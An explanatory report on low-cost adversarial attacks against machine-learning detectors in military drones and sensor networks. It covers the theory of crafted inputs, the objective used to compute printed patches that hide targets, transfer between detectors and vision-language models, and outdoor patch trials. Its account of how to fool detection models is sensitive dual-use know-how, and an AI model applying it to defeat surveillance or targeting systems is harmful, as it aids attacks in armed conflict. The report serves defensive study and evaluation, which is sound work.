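# Low-Cost Attacks on the Machine Learning in Military Drones and Sensor Networks, and the Defences Against Them

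## How drones and sensor networks use machine learning, and what a low-budget adversary has

Military drones are uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles and boats that armed forces use for surveillance, transport and attack. Many now run software built with machine learning. To build software that recognises tanks, for example, engineers give a program thousands of labelled pictures instead of writing rules for what a tank looks like. The program adjusts its internal numbers until its answers match the labels, and the finished program is called a model. Ground networks of cameras, microphones and radars also use models to distinguish approaching drones from birds, wind and traffic. These models make mistakes that people would not, and an opponent who learns what triggers the mistakes can cause them on purpose. Researchers call the study of these attacks and the defences against them adversarial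 machine learning.

Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said that drones carry out 95 percent of battlefield strikes in the war in Ukraine, according to *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026). That figure covers all drones, most of which depend little on AI. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) describes the typical drone as a cheap first-person-view (FPV) model, which a pilot steers by watching live video from its camera. Russia and Ukraine build millions of drones a year, most of them this type.

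### One image on its way through a drone

As a small attack drone flies towards a truck parked under a line of trees, its camera produces a few dozen pictures a second, each a grid of numbers for brightness and colour. An on-board computer passes the pictures to a detector, a model that draws boxes around objects and names them, each with a confidence score (such as "truck, 0.83"). The computer is often one of Nvidia's Jetson boards, the most widely fielded chips for such work according to *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, a paper from the AI governance research institute GovAI. A Ukrainian soldier quoted by Мартищенко in *«Знайшов – уразив»*, for Radio Svoboda, says the software marks the target with a small square from a kilometre away, when the pilot may not see it at all.

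The detector processes each frame separately. A tracker is a model that follows one chosen object from frame to frame, usually by searching near the object's last position for the part of the image that matches it best. If the detector misses the truck in one frame out of ten, the tracker bridges the gap. But once the tracker drifts from the truck to a bush beside it, every later search starts from the bush. An attacker may therefore need to mislead a tracker only briefly, whereas hiding from a detector requires success in nearly every frame.

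Some drones also use sensor fusion, which combines the readings of several sensors into one judgement. Wilson and Donnelly, in *Artificial Intelligence, Drones and Cyber Warfare*, describe a system that uses optical, infrared, acoustic and radar data to calculate a probability score for each possible target, and locks on once the score passes a preset limit. A heat camera can pick up a warm engine that smoke hides from an ordinary camera, so an attacker has to deal with both. But every extra sensor adds weight and needs more power and computing, and Steckler judges that the small expendable drones most common in Ukraine cannot meet those demands.

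Some drones use the pictures to navigate when satellite positioning fails. Their software either estimates the drone's movement from the way the ground shifts between frames or matches landmarks and terrain to a stored map. Steckler notes that this works best high up, where satellite images offer a reference, and worse for low-flying FPV drones. Other drones send the pictures to a pilot. On the Ukrainian drones that Wilson and Donnelly describe, the pilot flies by hand to the area, finds the target on the screen and draws a box around it, and then the software steers. Steckler calls this last step terminal guidance. The drone continues towards the target the pilot selected, even if it loses its link to the pilot.

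Before the operator selects a target, an attacker has to deceive the operator as well as any model, but once the link drops, the attacker has to deceive only the model. Steckler reports that some units lower the resolution of the transmitted video to make the drone harder to find, so the operator may get a worse picture than the model receives.

A ground network that watches for drones has a similar processing chain but more kinds of sensor. Software turns each second or so of sound from its microphones into a spectrogram, a picture of how loud each pitch is over time. A model trained on spectrograms can tell propellers from a motorcycle. Radar measures distance from an echo's delay and speed from its change in frequency. Birds and small drones return echoes of similar strength, so a model tells them apart, partly by the flicker that spinning blades add. A person cannot check the output of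 either sensor at a glance, so many networks use them to point a camera, whose images go through another detector. Fusion software matches the reports by time and place, gives less weight to those that no other sensor supports, and puts a track on an operator's map. The operator then sends an interceptor, raises an alarm or waits. Such a network has several viewpoints and can use larger computers than a drone can, but its sensors stay in fixed places for months, where an opponent can study them.

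### Training, thresholds and distribution shift

To train a detector, people first draw boxes by hand on thousands of pictures and name what is inside each box. The untrained model is a long chain of additions and multiplications with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. The boxes it first produces for the same pictures are nonsense. A formula called the loss measures the gap between the model's boxes and the human ones in position, name and confidence. The training program works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it, and goes through the whole collection many times. In symbols, the program looks for the weights *w* that minimise the average of *L*(*f*(*x*; *w*), *y*), where *x* is a picture, *y* is its hand-drawn boxes, *f* is the model and *L* is the loss.

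Training does not limit the model to the features a person would use. If most of the tanks in the training pictures stand on mud, the model can come to use mud as part of the evidence for "tank". An attacker can also use the training calculation to adjust the picture instead of the weights, which is how most crafted inputs are made.

A trained detector proposes far more boxes than there are objects, most of them with very low confidence scores. The software discards every box that scores below a chosen threshold, such as 0.5. If a network has ten cameras that each analyse one picture a second, and one picture in 10,000 gives a false alarm, the operators face about 86 false alarms a day. A higher threshold would remove some of these, but the detector would also miss more real drones that are distant or half hidden. To hide a truck when the threshold is 0.5, an attacker only needs to lower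 its score below that, for example from 0.62 to 0.48.

Distribution shift is a difference between what a model sees in use and what it saw in training. Snow causes it if the training pictures date from summer, as does a new camera or a metal cage that a crew has welded over a tank. Military models are especially vulnerable because training data are scarce. Steckler compares them with the driverless cars of Waymo, whose latest dataset covers more than 500,000 hours of driving in the places where the cars work, and finds no similar dataset for combat. In 2024 the manager of Project Linchpin, a US Army programme to supply AI, said the army's data were in "pretty tough shape", scattered and unlabelled. Fitting detectors on small devices reduces performance further. By Steckler's account, the best ones that fit perform roughly 30 percent worse than their laboratory versions.

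The usual remedy is to retrain the model on new images. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026), a study for the think tank CSIS, describes Mushtra-E, a Russian product that automates the cycle from new images to an updated model. It accepts only trusted data from the user's own aircraft. This keeps out files from outsiders, but an adversary can still arrange the scenes that the aircraft photograph.

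### How far autonomy had come by late 2026

In March 2025, CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reported that partial autonomy was already in use but fully autonomous warfare remained an aspiration. Its best-known estimate is that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their target from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Steckler repeats this estimate and adds that strike precision stayed low.

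*Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (McAuliffe, 2026) reports that by September 2026 both sides in the war had drones that use AI to navigate, recognise targets and guide themselves in. McAuliffe judges that fully autonomous drones did not yet dominate the battlefield, but that hundreds or thousands could plausibly be in operation within a few years. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as early as 2027 (Kakissis, 2026, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*).

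The sources disagree about whether any drone already flies without a pilot. Steckler, writing in August 2026, states that every uncrewed system still needs at least one. Bondar had concluded in April that Russia has "likely fielded" a fully autonomous drone, the V2U. Ukrainian specialists who took apart intercepted V2Us found a computer able to run recognition software, but none of the communication parts that a remote pilot would need. In combat, V2Us appeared to choose targets independently and to coordinate in groups by visual markings. This is decent evidence that nobody steers the drone, but not of how often it picks the right target, and Bondar mentions civilian casualties. The V2U looks like an exception to Steckler's rule. With most drones, a pilot still chooses the target and software helps with the last stretch of the flight.

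An attacker targeting a typical drone currently faces a small detector, a tracker and a pilot, and larger models will not change this immediately. GovAI points out that the most capable models need computing power outside the drone, so they depend on a link that an enemy can jam, while models small enough to run on board have narrower abilities. It expects one to three years to pass before a model as capable as today's best fits on most drones, and a model that fits may still be too slow or unreliable for combat.

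### Where an attack can enter

An opponent can get at this chain through the input while the system runs, through the training data, or through the supply chain.

An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately altered to make a trained model get it wrong. The alteration may be digital, or it may be a physical adversarial patch, which is a printed or painted pattern that an attacker computes to fool a model and places in the scene. The drone's sensor picks up the patch, so the attacker doesn't have to touch the drone.

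In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts the training data so that the trained model misbehaves. The fault may be general, or it may be a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger chosen by the attacker is present.

Supply-chain compromise means tampering with a part, program, dataset or pretrained model before its user receives it. A poisoned dataset that a developer downloads is therefore an example of both data poisoning and supply-chain compromise. In Bondar's inventory of Russian drones, more than half of the 705 AI-related components that investigators identified came from companies with headquarters in the United States, including 57 percent of the processors and 69 percent of the memory. Russian developers also build on Western and Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. These findings show reliance on outside suppliers, but they are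 not evidence of tampering.

Jamming and spoofing are older than attacks on machine learning and work whether or not the target uses a model. Jamming blocks a radio signal with interference, and spoofing sends a forged one. In *Electronic Warfare Cyberattacks, Countermeasures and Modern Defensive Strategies of UAV Avionics*, Yu, Kolotylo and colleagues (2025) class jamming as an attack on the link between drone and command centre. They class satellite-navigation spoofing as an attack on how the drone functions, because a false position can lead it off course and even let a thief take it. They write that jamming was first used in combat in the Russo-Japanese War, when a Russian operator transmitted over the signals the Japanese were using to correct their naval gunfire.

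| Method | What it acts on | Works on a system without a trained model? |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Radio link or satellite signal | Yes |
| Satellite-navigation spoofing | Position receiver | Yes |
| Ordinary concealment | What any observer can see | Yes |
| Adversarial input | A model's reading of the scene | No |
| Data poisoning | A model's training | No |
| Supply-chain compromise | Parts, programs, data or models before delivery | Yes for parts and programs, no for data and models |

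Concealment is the hardest method to classify as an attack on machine learning specifically, because a net or a wood hides a truck from both pilots and detectors. It may not always work equally well against both, if a Russian claim is right. Lenta.ru's *Влияние дронов с ИИ на маскировку в зоне СВО оценили* (2026) repeats a Telegram channel's account of a drone that found a Ukrainian armoured vehicle under trees from fragments of its shape, its movement and changes between frames. The claim comes from one side and has no independent support, but the mechanism is plausible. Decoys are also hard to classify, because a good dummy tank fools a person as well as a model.

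Steckler presents autonomy as an answer to jamming, because a drone that navigates and decides on board has no link to lose. More effective jamming therefore gives an army more reason to hand tasks to models, which makes the newer attacks on those models more useful to an adversary. Fibre-optic cable is an alternative answer to jamming that keeps the pilot connected, so a person can still check the model's output.

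### What "low-budget" means

A low-budget adversary is an opponent who has only consumer hardware, public software and little access to the target system. "Budget" here covers four resources, and having more of one does not always make up for lacking another.

An adversary's resources can be divided into money, skill, knowledge and access. Money pays for computers, printing, paint and decoys. Skill is the ability to compute an attack and make it work outdoors. It may be getting easier to acquire: *How AI is fighting in the war in Ukraine* (Poda, 2026) cites a report by the AI company Anthropic that Russian operators hand whole espionage and weapons workflows to AI agents. Knowledge is what the attacker knows about the target model. A white-box attack assumes full knowledge, including the model's weights. A black-box attack assumes no knowledge of the model's internals, though some black-box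 attackers can send it inputs and learn from its outputs. Those who cannot usually compute the attack on a public detector and hope it transfers, meaning that it also works on a different model. Access is the chance to put something in front of the sensor, slip data into a training set, handle parts before delivery, or try an attack and see the result.

Steckler recalls that US Marines once fooled an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. The boxes cost almost nothing, and the trick required no training in machine learning. People in a trial can find out whether the camera raised an alarm and try something else if it did, but soldiers under an enemy drone lack that access. They might have to capture a drone or suffer casualties to learn whether a box works.

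The evidence on such attacks is of six kinds, each with its own limits. Theory can explain why a weakness exists but not how often it matters in combat. Computer experiments can measure an attack exactly, though only on the images and models the researchers chose. Tests of a defence can show that it fails, but not that it would withstand attacks nobody tried. Field trials add real light, distance and movement, usually over only a few runs. Case reports and battlefield observations can establish that something happened but seldom its success rate. Cost estimates can compare what the two sides spend, but they are only as reliable as their assumptions.

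## Theory and computer experiments: why crafted inputs work and what the attacker must know

A detector's score for a truck depends on many thousands of pixel values. If an attacker changes each value slightly in the direction that lowers the score, the effects can add up to a large drop, even when the changes are too small for a person to notice. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy worked this out for the simplest kind of model in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), and most later attacks build on their calculation.

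### Why small changes add up

A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. For an image with *n* pixel values, the score is

*s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

Suppose that a positive score means "truck". If someone changes every pixel value by an amount *e*, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, each change raises the score. The total rise is

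*e* × (|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*ₙ|)

Reversing every change lowers the score by the same amount. A grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, so if the average absolute weight is 0.01, the absolute weights add up to 100. Changing every pixel by 0.01 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, each in the direction that lowers the score, reduces the score by 1.0. That change is less than three of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image. A truck that scored 0.8 now scores −0.2, and the model no longer reports it.

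Random noise of the same strength does very little, because most of the changes cancel out when each pixel is equally likely to go up or down. With 10,000 weights of size 0.01, the score typically moves by about 0.01, a hundredth as much as with the crafted change. A model can therefore work on grainy video and still fail on a crafted picture. Training on noisy pictures does not help much. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits with random noise added. The networks still misclassified 86 to 90 percent of crafted digits, about as many as a network trained without noise.

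High resolution offers no protection by itself. To cancel a score, the attacker has to change each pixel by the score divided by the sum of the absolute weights. If the average absolute weight stays the same, that sum grows with the number of pixels, so each pixel needs a smaller change. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) derives a similar formula and names the large number of inputs as a potential cause of this vulnerability.

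Real detectors pass the image through many layers and are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues treated a deep network as if it were linear for small changes to the image. Their fast gradient sign method uses the same calculation as training to find how each pixel affects the loss, then moves every pixel by *e* in the direction that increases the loss. One network misread 89.4 percent of the digits they altered this way, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent, although people could still read the digits.

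The linear argument does not fully explain why crafted inputs work. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) measured how networks respond along the line from a normal picture to its crafted version, and found more bends there than in a random direction. The attack therefore works even though its assumption of a straight-line response fails. Many later attacks rely less on this assumption because they take a series of small steps and recalculate the direction after each one.

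A newer explanation is that networks represent more concepts than they have internal dimensions, so the concepts have to overlap, which researchers call superposition. A change aimed at one concept then disturbs others. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports that superposition was enough to make a network vulnerable in artificial test cases where the researchers could control the overlap. The explanation also covers transfer, because models trained on similar data develop similar overlaps, so a pattern that misleads one may mislead another. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) suggests that superposition could in theory explain everything known about crafted inputs, but its experiments support only the narrower conclusion that superposition is at least one of the causes.

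### From the whole image to a patch

An attacker can change every pixel only with access to the image after the camera has taken it. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) point out in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study by the American research organisation RAND, that someone with that access is already inside the defender's network and could do worse things there. They conclude that an opponent in the field has to change the scene instead.

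An adversarial patch changes far fewer pixels but changes each much more, so people can see it. In the linear example, a patch that covers 4 percent of the picture affects 400 pixels. If it changes each by 0.5, the score can move by 400 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 2.0, twice the effect of the faint change to the whole image.

Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, computed a patch about 40 centimetres square that hides a person from the detector YOLOv2. Others have since used much the same objective. A program keeps the detector's weights fixed and adjusts only the colours of the patch *P*, looking for the lowest value of

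average over pictures and views of [highest score] + *a* × *U*(*P*) + *b* × *D*(*P*)

where *U* measures how far the colours are from those a printer can produce, *D* measures fine detail, and *a* and *b* set how much each penalty counts.

The objective uses the highest score because a single box above the threshold is enough to reveal the target. Once the program has lowered the top box's score, another box has the highest score, and the program lowers that one next.

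Averaging over many views keeps the pattern from depending on one exact angle or shade, so that it doesn't work in only one photograph. Thys and colleagues pasted the patch onto pictures of many different people, and each time rotated it by up to 20 degrees, resized it, varied its brightness and contrast, and added noise. A pattern made this way tends to be weaker in any single view than one made for that view alone.

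The colour penalty is needed because a screen shows colours that ink cannot reproduce. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours, and the scanned colours were on average 46 percent less vivid than those requested.

The penalty on fine detail favours smooth areas of colour, which survive blur and distance better. Shrestha and colleagues give the example of a two-metre pattern of 256 by 256 points, seen from a height at which each camera pixel covers 5.6 centimetres of ground. The camera averages about seven points in each direction into one pixel of a single colour.

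Thys and colleagues also tested a patch of random noise as a control. At a fixed threshold, the detector still found 87 percent of the people behind the noise patch but only 26 percent of those behind the computed one, so most of the effect came from the pattern rather than from covering part of the person. YOLOv2 gave each box one score for containing any object and others for the type of object. Lowering only the score for "person" was much less effective, and the detector still found 78 percent of the people. Patches that targeted the type of object tended to make the detector report something else, and one looked like a teddy bear. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) applied the same kind of objective to aircraft seen from above and left out the type score for the same reason.

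### RAND's experiment on attacker knowledge

The program above needs the detector's weights, which an opponent rarely has. In 2022 Zhang and colleagues measured how much that matters. They trained a small network to sort pictures into ten types, such as cars, ships and dogs, with 73 percent accuracy. They then attacked it with the fast gradient sign method under five assumptions about what the attacker knew. An attacker without the weights had to train a stand-in model and compute the attack on that. If the attacker did not know the architecture, meaning the arrangement of the network's layers, the stand-in's architecture was a wrong guess.

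| What the attacker knew | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights | 65 | 8% |
| Training data and architecture | 63 | 10% |
| Architecture only | 58 | 15% |
| Training data only | 57 | 16% |
| Neither | 55 | 18% |

The attack was only ten points less effective when the attacker knew nothing. The model was close to useless in every case, since random guessing among ten equally common types would be right 10 percent of the time. When RAND blurred the least informed attacker's data to imitate a different camera, the attack lost only two more points.

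These numbers overstate what an attacker could expect against a fielded detector. The pictures came from CIFAR-10, a public collection of 32-by-32-pixel images that each show one object. RAND suggests the attack may have worked so well because the pictures are so alike that a stand-in trained on separate ones ends up very similar to the target. The wrong guess about the target's architecture may also have been close. The study describes the target as having 64 hidden layers and the stand-in 32, but a note describes a three-layer network, so the two probably differed in the width of their layers rather than in their basic design.

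RAND's attacker also had an easier task, because it could alter every pixel and any wrong label counted as a success. Someone hiding a truck from a detector controls only a small part of the picture and has to suppress every box that fits the truck. A wrong label may not be enough, since a drone may still attack a truck that its detector calls a car. RAND's target model was also weak. It was a small network chosen because it was quick to train, and public models score much higher on the same pictures. RAND warns that results will vary and recommends that the US Department of Defense repeat the test on the models it uses.

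### Transfer between current detectors

In recent tests on detectors, not knowing the target model reduced an attack's success much more. *AdvSerial* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) computed clothing patterns against one pedestrian detector and tried them on others. The detectors were several versions of YOLO, a family of fast detectors that process the image in one pass; Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions and then labels them; and D-DETR, which is built on the transformer, the architecture behind language models. A pattern made for YOLOv5 succeeded against YOLOv2 in 87 percent of cases. Patterns made for YOLO models succeeded against Faster R-CNN in only 4 to 30 percent of cases, and against D-DETR in 16 to 62 percent. Patterns made for D-DETR succeeded against YOLO models in about 74 percent. An attacker who doesn't know the target model may therefore do better by computing patterns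 against a transformer, although the evidence covers only one transformer and one type of target.

In a separate comparison in the same paper, the team's own pattern, computed on YOLOv2, succeeded against Faster R-CNN in 79 percent of cases, far above the 4 to 30 percent in the transfer test. The best older pattern in that comparison reached 30 percent, and a plain grey patch reached 6 percent. The measured success rate evidently depends heavily on the choice of test.

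Patterns made to fool old detectors do poorly on new ones. Huang and colleagues tested seven earlier patterns, all computed on YOLOv2, against YOLOv8, YOLOv10 and YOLOv12, which still found 83 to 98 percent of the people. Their own pattern cut this to 64 percent on YOLOv8 and 67 percent on YOLOv10, but YOLOv12 still found 92 percent. In *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026) tested eleven current models on photographs of people wearing shirts that earlier researchers had designed to fool older detectors. Every model found at least 95 percent of the wearers. An opponent's cheapest option is to download a published pattern, but it will probably do little against a current detector.

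Some papers from 2026 report better transfer. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) found that its patches transferred well between YOLO versions, and from YOLO to Faster R-CNN and back. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) computed patches against two detectors at once and reports substantial effects on other detectors. This makes sense, because a pattern that has to fool two different designs can't depend on the quirks of one. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) tested patterns that resemble military camouflage on several YOLO models. Detection performance fell by about 0.37 on average compared with ordinary reference patterns. This is better evidence than a comparison with bare targets, but it covers only one family of detectors.

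The weaker results include those in *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), which tested patches made to fool image classifiers on five object detectors. Mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that falls when a detector misses objects, raises false alarms or places boxes badly, dropped from 45.7 to 41.5 for YOLOv11 and from 36.9 to 33.6 for Faster R-CNN. Adding image noise to the patches lowered the scores to 25.5 and 20.9. The comparison has no figures for noise alone, so it does not show how much of the further drop the patches caused. Patches computed on low-resolution pictures also usually do badly in high-resolution driving scenes, according to *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025).

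Most of these tests still favour the attacker by providing the detector's training data, even if the attacker doesn't know its architecture. Huang and colleagues used only detectors already trained on COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) did the same, testing its patches on 21 YOLO models. If similar data produce similar weaknesses, as the superposition papers argue, a detector trained on an army's own drone footage should be harder to fool. This protection is weaker when developers start from public models, as Russian drone makers do, according to Bondar.

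An attacker who can send pictures to the target and see its outputs does better than one who must guess. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) reports strong effects on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN under black-box conditions, and a substantial effect on a transformer. *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) compared plain transfer with an attack on a stand-in model that imitates the target's outputs. The stand-in raised success rates for every type of attack, but it and the target were two sizes of the same YOLO model. An opponent in the field can seldom query an enemy drone.

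### Transformers and models that take instructions in words

Newer models let the user name the target in words. Open-vocabulary detectors match regions of the image to a phrase such as "a parked car". Vision-language models take a picture with a written request and answer in text, which can include the coordinates of a box. Liang and colleagues attacked both kinds, and ordinary detectors, with a patch covering the middle of a person. Their attacker had full knowledge of each model. They counted only pictures in which the model still found the person behind a grey square of the same size, so covering the person could not explain the failures.

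| Model | Type | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | Ordinary detector | 78% |
| YOLO26s | Ordinary detector | 65% |
| RT-DETRv2 | Ordinary detector, transformer | 62% |
| Grounding DINO (small version) | Open-vocabulary detector | 64% |
| YOLO-World | Open-vocabulary detector | 18% |
| InternVL3-2B | Vision-language model | 58% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Vision-language model | 20% |
| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | Vision-language model | 9% |

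Neither a transformer architecture nor the ability to process language made a model safe. Among the vision-language models, the attack's success depended heavily on the format of the model's answer. InternVL3 begins each box with a special marker, and a patch that makes the marker unlikely removes the box. Qwen3-VL and MiniCPM write coordinates as ordinary text, so the attack could only shift the box. Their low failure rates may understate their vulnerability, because Liang and colleagues tried only attacks designed to make boxes disappear. Rewording the request to MiniCPM, with the same patch, raised its failure rate from 9 to as much as 43 percent.

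Liang and colleagues consider misplaced boxes more dangerous than missing ones, because later software cannot detect the error. This is true for a drone already steering towards a selected target, which could follow the wrong box. But for a drone searching an area, a missing box is just as hard to notice, because the detector gives the same output for an empty field.

Attacks also transfer to models whose weights are secret. *ADVEDM* (2025) used four public models to compute faint changes to whole images, then tested them on commercial vision-language models of the time, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. Its two methods were roughly 20 and 30 percent less successful than attacks by someone who knew part of the target model. *Vision Transformers* (2025) also reports that patches made for older detector designs transfer to transformer classifiers. But it leaves a comparison with random noise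 to future work, so some of its successes may come from the patch covering the object.

Crafted inputs had the least effect on ordinary detectors in the test closest to a military drone's view. Shrestha and colleagues placed computed decals on the roofs of rendered vehicles, limiting them from the start to the size of a real roof panel and the detail visible from the air. In their main comparison, the decals raised the failure rate of each of four detectors by at most 2.6 percentage points more than an ordinary design of the same size did, even for the detector whose weights the attacker had. Results varied much more for models that label every pixel instead of drawing boxes. One missed the vehicle in 77 percent of cases, against 17 percent with the ordinary design. An open-vocabulary model prompted with "a car" failed in 43 percent, against 33 percent.

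The result probably differs from Liang's 62 to 78 percent for ordinary detectors for several reasons. The decals could carry less detail, and Shrestha and colleagues had trained their detectors further on the same simulated city. They tested the decals on only three vehicles, so the result is imprecise, but it is still a better guide to overhead surveillance than tests on pedestrians photographed from the front.

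### What a digital test assumes

In most of these experiments, a program pasted the pattern into a finished image, so the model received it in the intended colours and place, with nothing in front of it. Liang and colleagues printed nothing, and "physical" in their title refers to the kind of attacker they had in mind. Their program varied the patch's rotation by up to 20 degrees and its brightness by up to 10 percent. A real patch may be shaded, covered in mud, bent, or too far away for the camera to resolve. Even in computer tests, the patch made by Thys and colleagues tended to fail when it was off-centre.

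An attack's success rate on single pictures is also a poor guide to its effect on video. Zhang and colleagues calculated that if a patch worked in 99 percent of frames, a detector processing 30 frames a second would still identify the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds on average, often enough to track it. They assumed that errors in different frames are independent, but neighbouring frames look alike, so a real detector might fail for longer stretches and then recover for longer.

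*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) warns that academic attacks often ignore operating conditions and may fail in the real world. In RAND's own work, digital patches made with full knowledge of three overhead detectors cut detection to nearly zero, but printed patches on a real vehicle were much less effective.

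## Field trials of printed patterns against overhead cameras

RAND's outdoor test took place on a remote desert property in Kern County, California. A drone photographer followed and filmed a moving Jeep Wrangler, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 metres), with some lower passes. The researchers fixed adversarial patches to the Jeep's roof and laid others on the ground along its route. The roof patches were sheets of matte paper four feet (1.2 metres) square. Zhang and colleagues describe the trial briefly, and *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the technical details.

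The team attacked versions of the Faster R-CNN detector, each fine-tuned on a different set of overhead images. It first pasted the patches into test images from the same sets. The table gives the mean average precision for the larger of two patch sizes.

| Pictures used for the extra training | No patch | Random patch | Computed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Photographs of cars from aircraft | 45 | 27 | 0 |
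| Drone photographs of a Humvee | 71 | 71 | 2 |

The models could still detect the vehicles despite the low scores on the right. Average recall measures how many of the real vehicles appear among a model's 100 best boxes, and for the Humvee model it fell only from 77 to 73. RAND's program searched for patterns that raise the detector's total error, and the patterns it found did this largely by filling the patch with false boxes that outranked the true one, so the patch works as a decoy. Hartnett and colleagues acknowledge that putting it on the Jeep makes little tactical sense. They put it there to film it against varied backgrounds. Someone hiding a truck would do better with the objective in the previous section, which is to lower the detector's highest score.

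Hartnett and colleagues could not find a single outdoor frame in which a printed patch worked as intended. Zhang and colleagues report a partial effect. In frames taken from a height of about 100 feet, models that had drawn one box around the whole Jeep drew two once it carried patches. Above that height, the camera could not resolve the pattern and the effect stopped. The two groups differ mainly in what they count as success. Two boxes on one Jeep are an error, but an operator would still know where the Jeep is.

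To find the cause of the failure, the team photographed the printed patches up close with a phone. The model did draw false boxes on them. Patches pasted digitally into the desert footage also worked. Neither the printing nor the desert explains the failure by itself, so Hartnett and colleagues suspect the scale. In one digital example, shrinking either the patch or the picture around it to 89.5 percent of its size eliminated the effect.

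The printed patches were far too small. Each pixel of the satellite pictures covers 30 centimetres of ground, so a patch 160 pixels wide represents an object 48 metres across. The team printed it 1.2 metres across, 40 times smaller. It had also applied random resizing to only one of its eight patches, and random rotation or brightness changes to none, although averaging over many views is the usual way to make a pattern work outdoors. The satellite model performed poorly even without a patch, and the papers show example frames from the footage but give no failure rate. The trial is good evidence that a patch computed at the wrong scale fails, but weaker evidence about an attacker who knows the height of the enemy's camera.

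### Cars seen from 40 and 60 metres

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, gave the attacker that knowledge. They attacked YOLOv3, a detector they had trained further on overhead pictures of cars, so they had its weights. They also took 780 photographs of a side street from a tenth floor, 40 metres up, and 500 of a car park from a drone at 60 metres, and used them to compute separate patches for each place. To do this, they adapted the objective of Thys and colleagues, described in the previous section.

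Du and colleagues printed a patch of 1.19 by 0.84 metres for car roofs, and three strips, each 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide, to lie on the ground around a car. They then filmed three of their own cars with and without patches. The detector YOLOv3 gives each box an objectness score, which is its confidence that the box contains any object. Du and colleagues divided the average score with the patch by the average score without it. A ratio of 1 means the patch had no effect, and a lower ratio means a stronger attack.

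| Place, patch and conditions | Grey car | White car | Blue car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street, 40 m, roof patch, moving | 0.343 | 0.286 | – |
| Street, 40 m, roof patch, parked in sun | 0.251 | 0.285 | – |
| Street, 40 m, roof patch, parked in shade | 0.255 | 0.197 | – |
| Street, 40 m, strips on the ground, parked in sun | 0.429 | 0.748 | – |
| Car park, 60 m, roof patch, parked in sun | 0.509 | 0.746 | – |
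| Car park, 60 m, roof patch, parked in shade | – | – | 0.208 |

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, report the same eleven ratios in a table that cites Du and colleagues. The frame counts also match. The two papers therefore describe the same outdoor trial, and their agreement is not a replication. Woo and Lee add digital tests with the same kinds of patch.

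In the street, the roof patches would have hidden most cars. A car that normally scores 0.9 would average between 0.18 and 0.31, well below a threshold of 0.5. In the car park, a score of 0.9 would fall to 0.46 for the grey car but only to 0.67 for the white car, so the detector would probably still find the white car in most frames. The blue car did worst, but it scored lower than the others even without a patch.

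The roof patch worked better than the strips around the car on a real street, although the strips had cut objectness scores more in Woo and Lee's digital tests, by an average of 86 percent against 73 percent. On the street, the parked grey car in the sun kept 43 percent of its score with the strips and 25 percent with the roof patch. The white car kept 75 percent with the strips and 29 percent with the patch. Woo and Lee think this is because the strips work by changing the car's surroundings, which depends on exact placement and viewpoint, while a roof patch stays in the same position on the car. By another measure, the roof patch was already slightly better in the digital tests, where it cut mean average precision to 6.0, against 7.5 for the strips.

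Du and colleagues also tried to make patches that work in bad weather by simulating rain, fog and snow while computing them. In digital tests, these patches lowered objectness scores less than the ordinary ones did, even in images with simulated weather, so the team did not print them.

### How much a plain sheet would have done

Any sheet of paper on a car's roof hides part of the car, so a fair test needs a control, an ordinary object of the same size in the same place. Du and colleagues filmed no such control outdoors, but Woo and Lee included one in their digital tests. The detector's mean average precision was 56.2 without a patch, 20.0 with a roof patch of random colours, and 6.0 with the computed patch. The random patch alone therefore caused 36.2 points of the 50.2-point fall, or 72 percent, and the computed pattern added the other 14.0.

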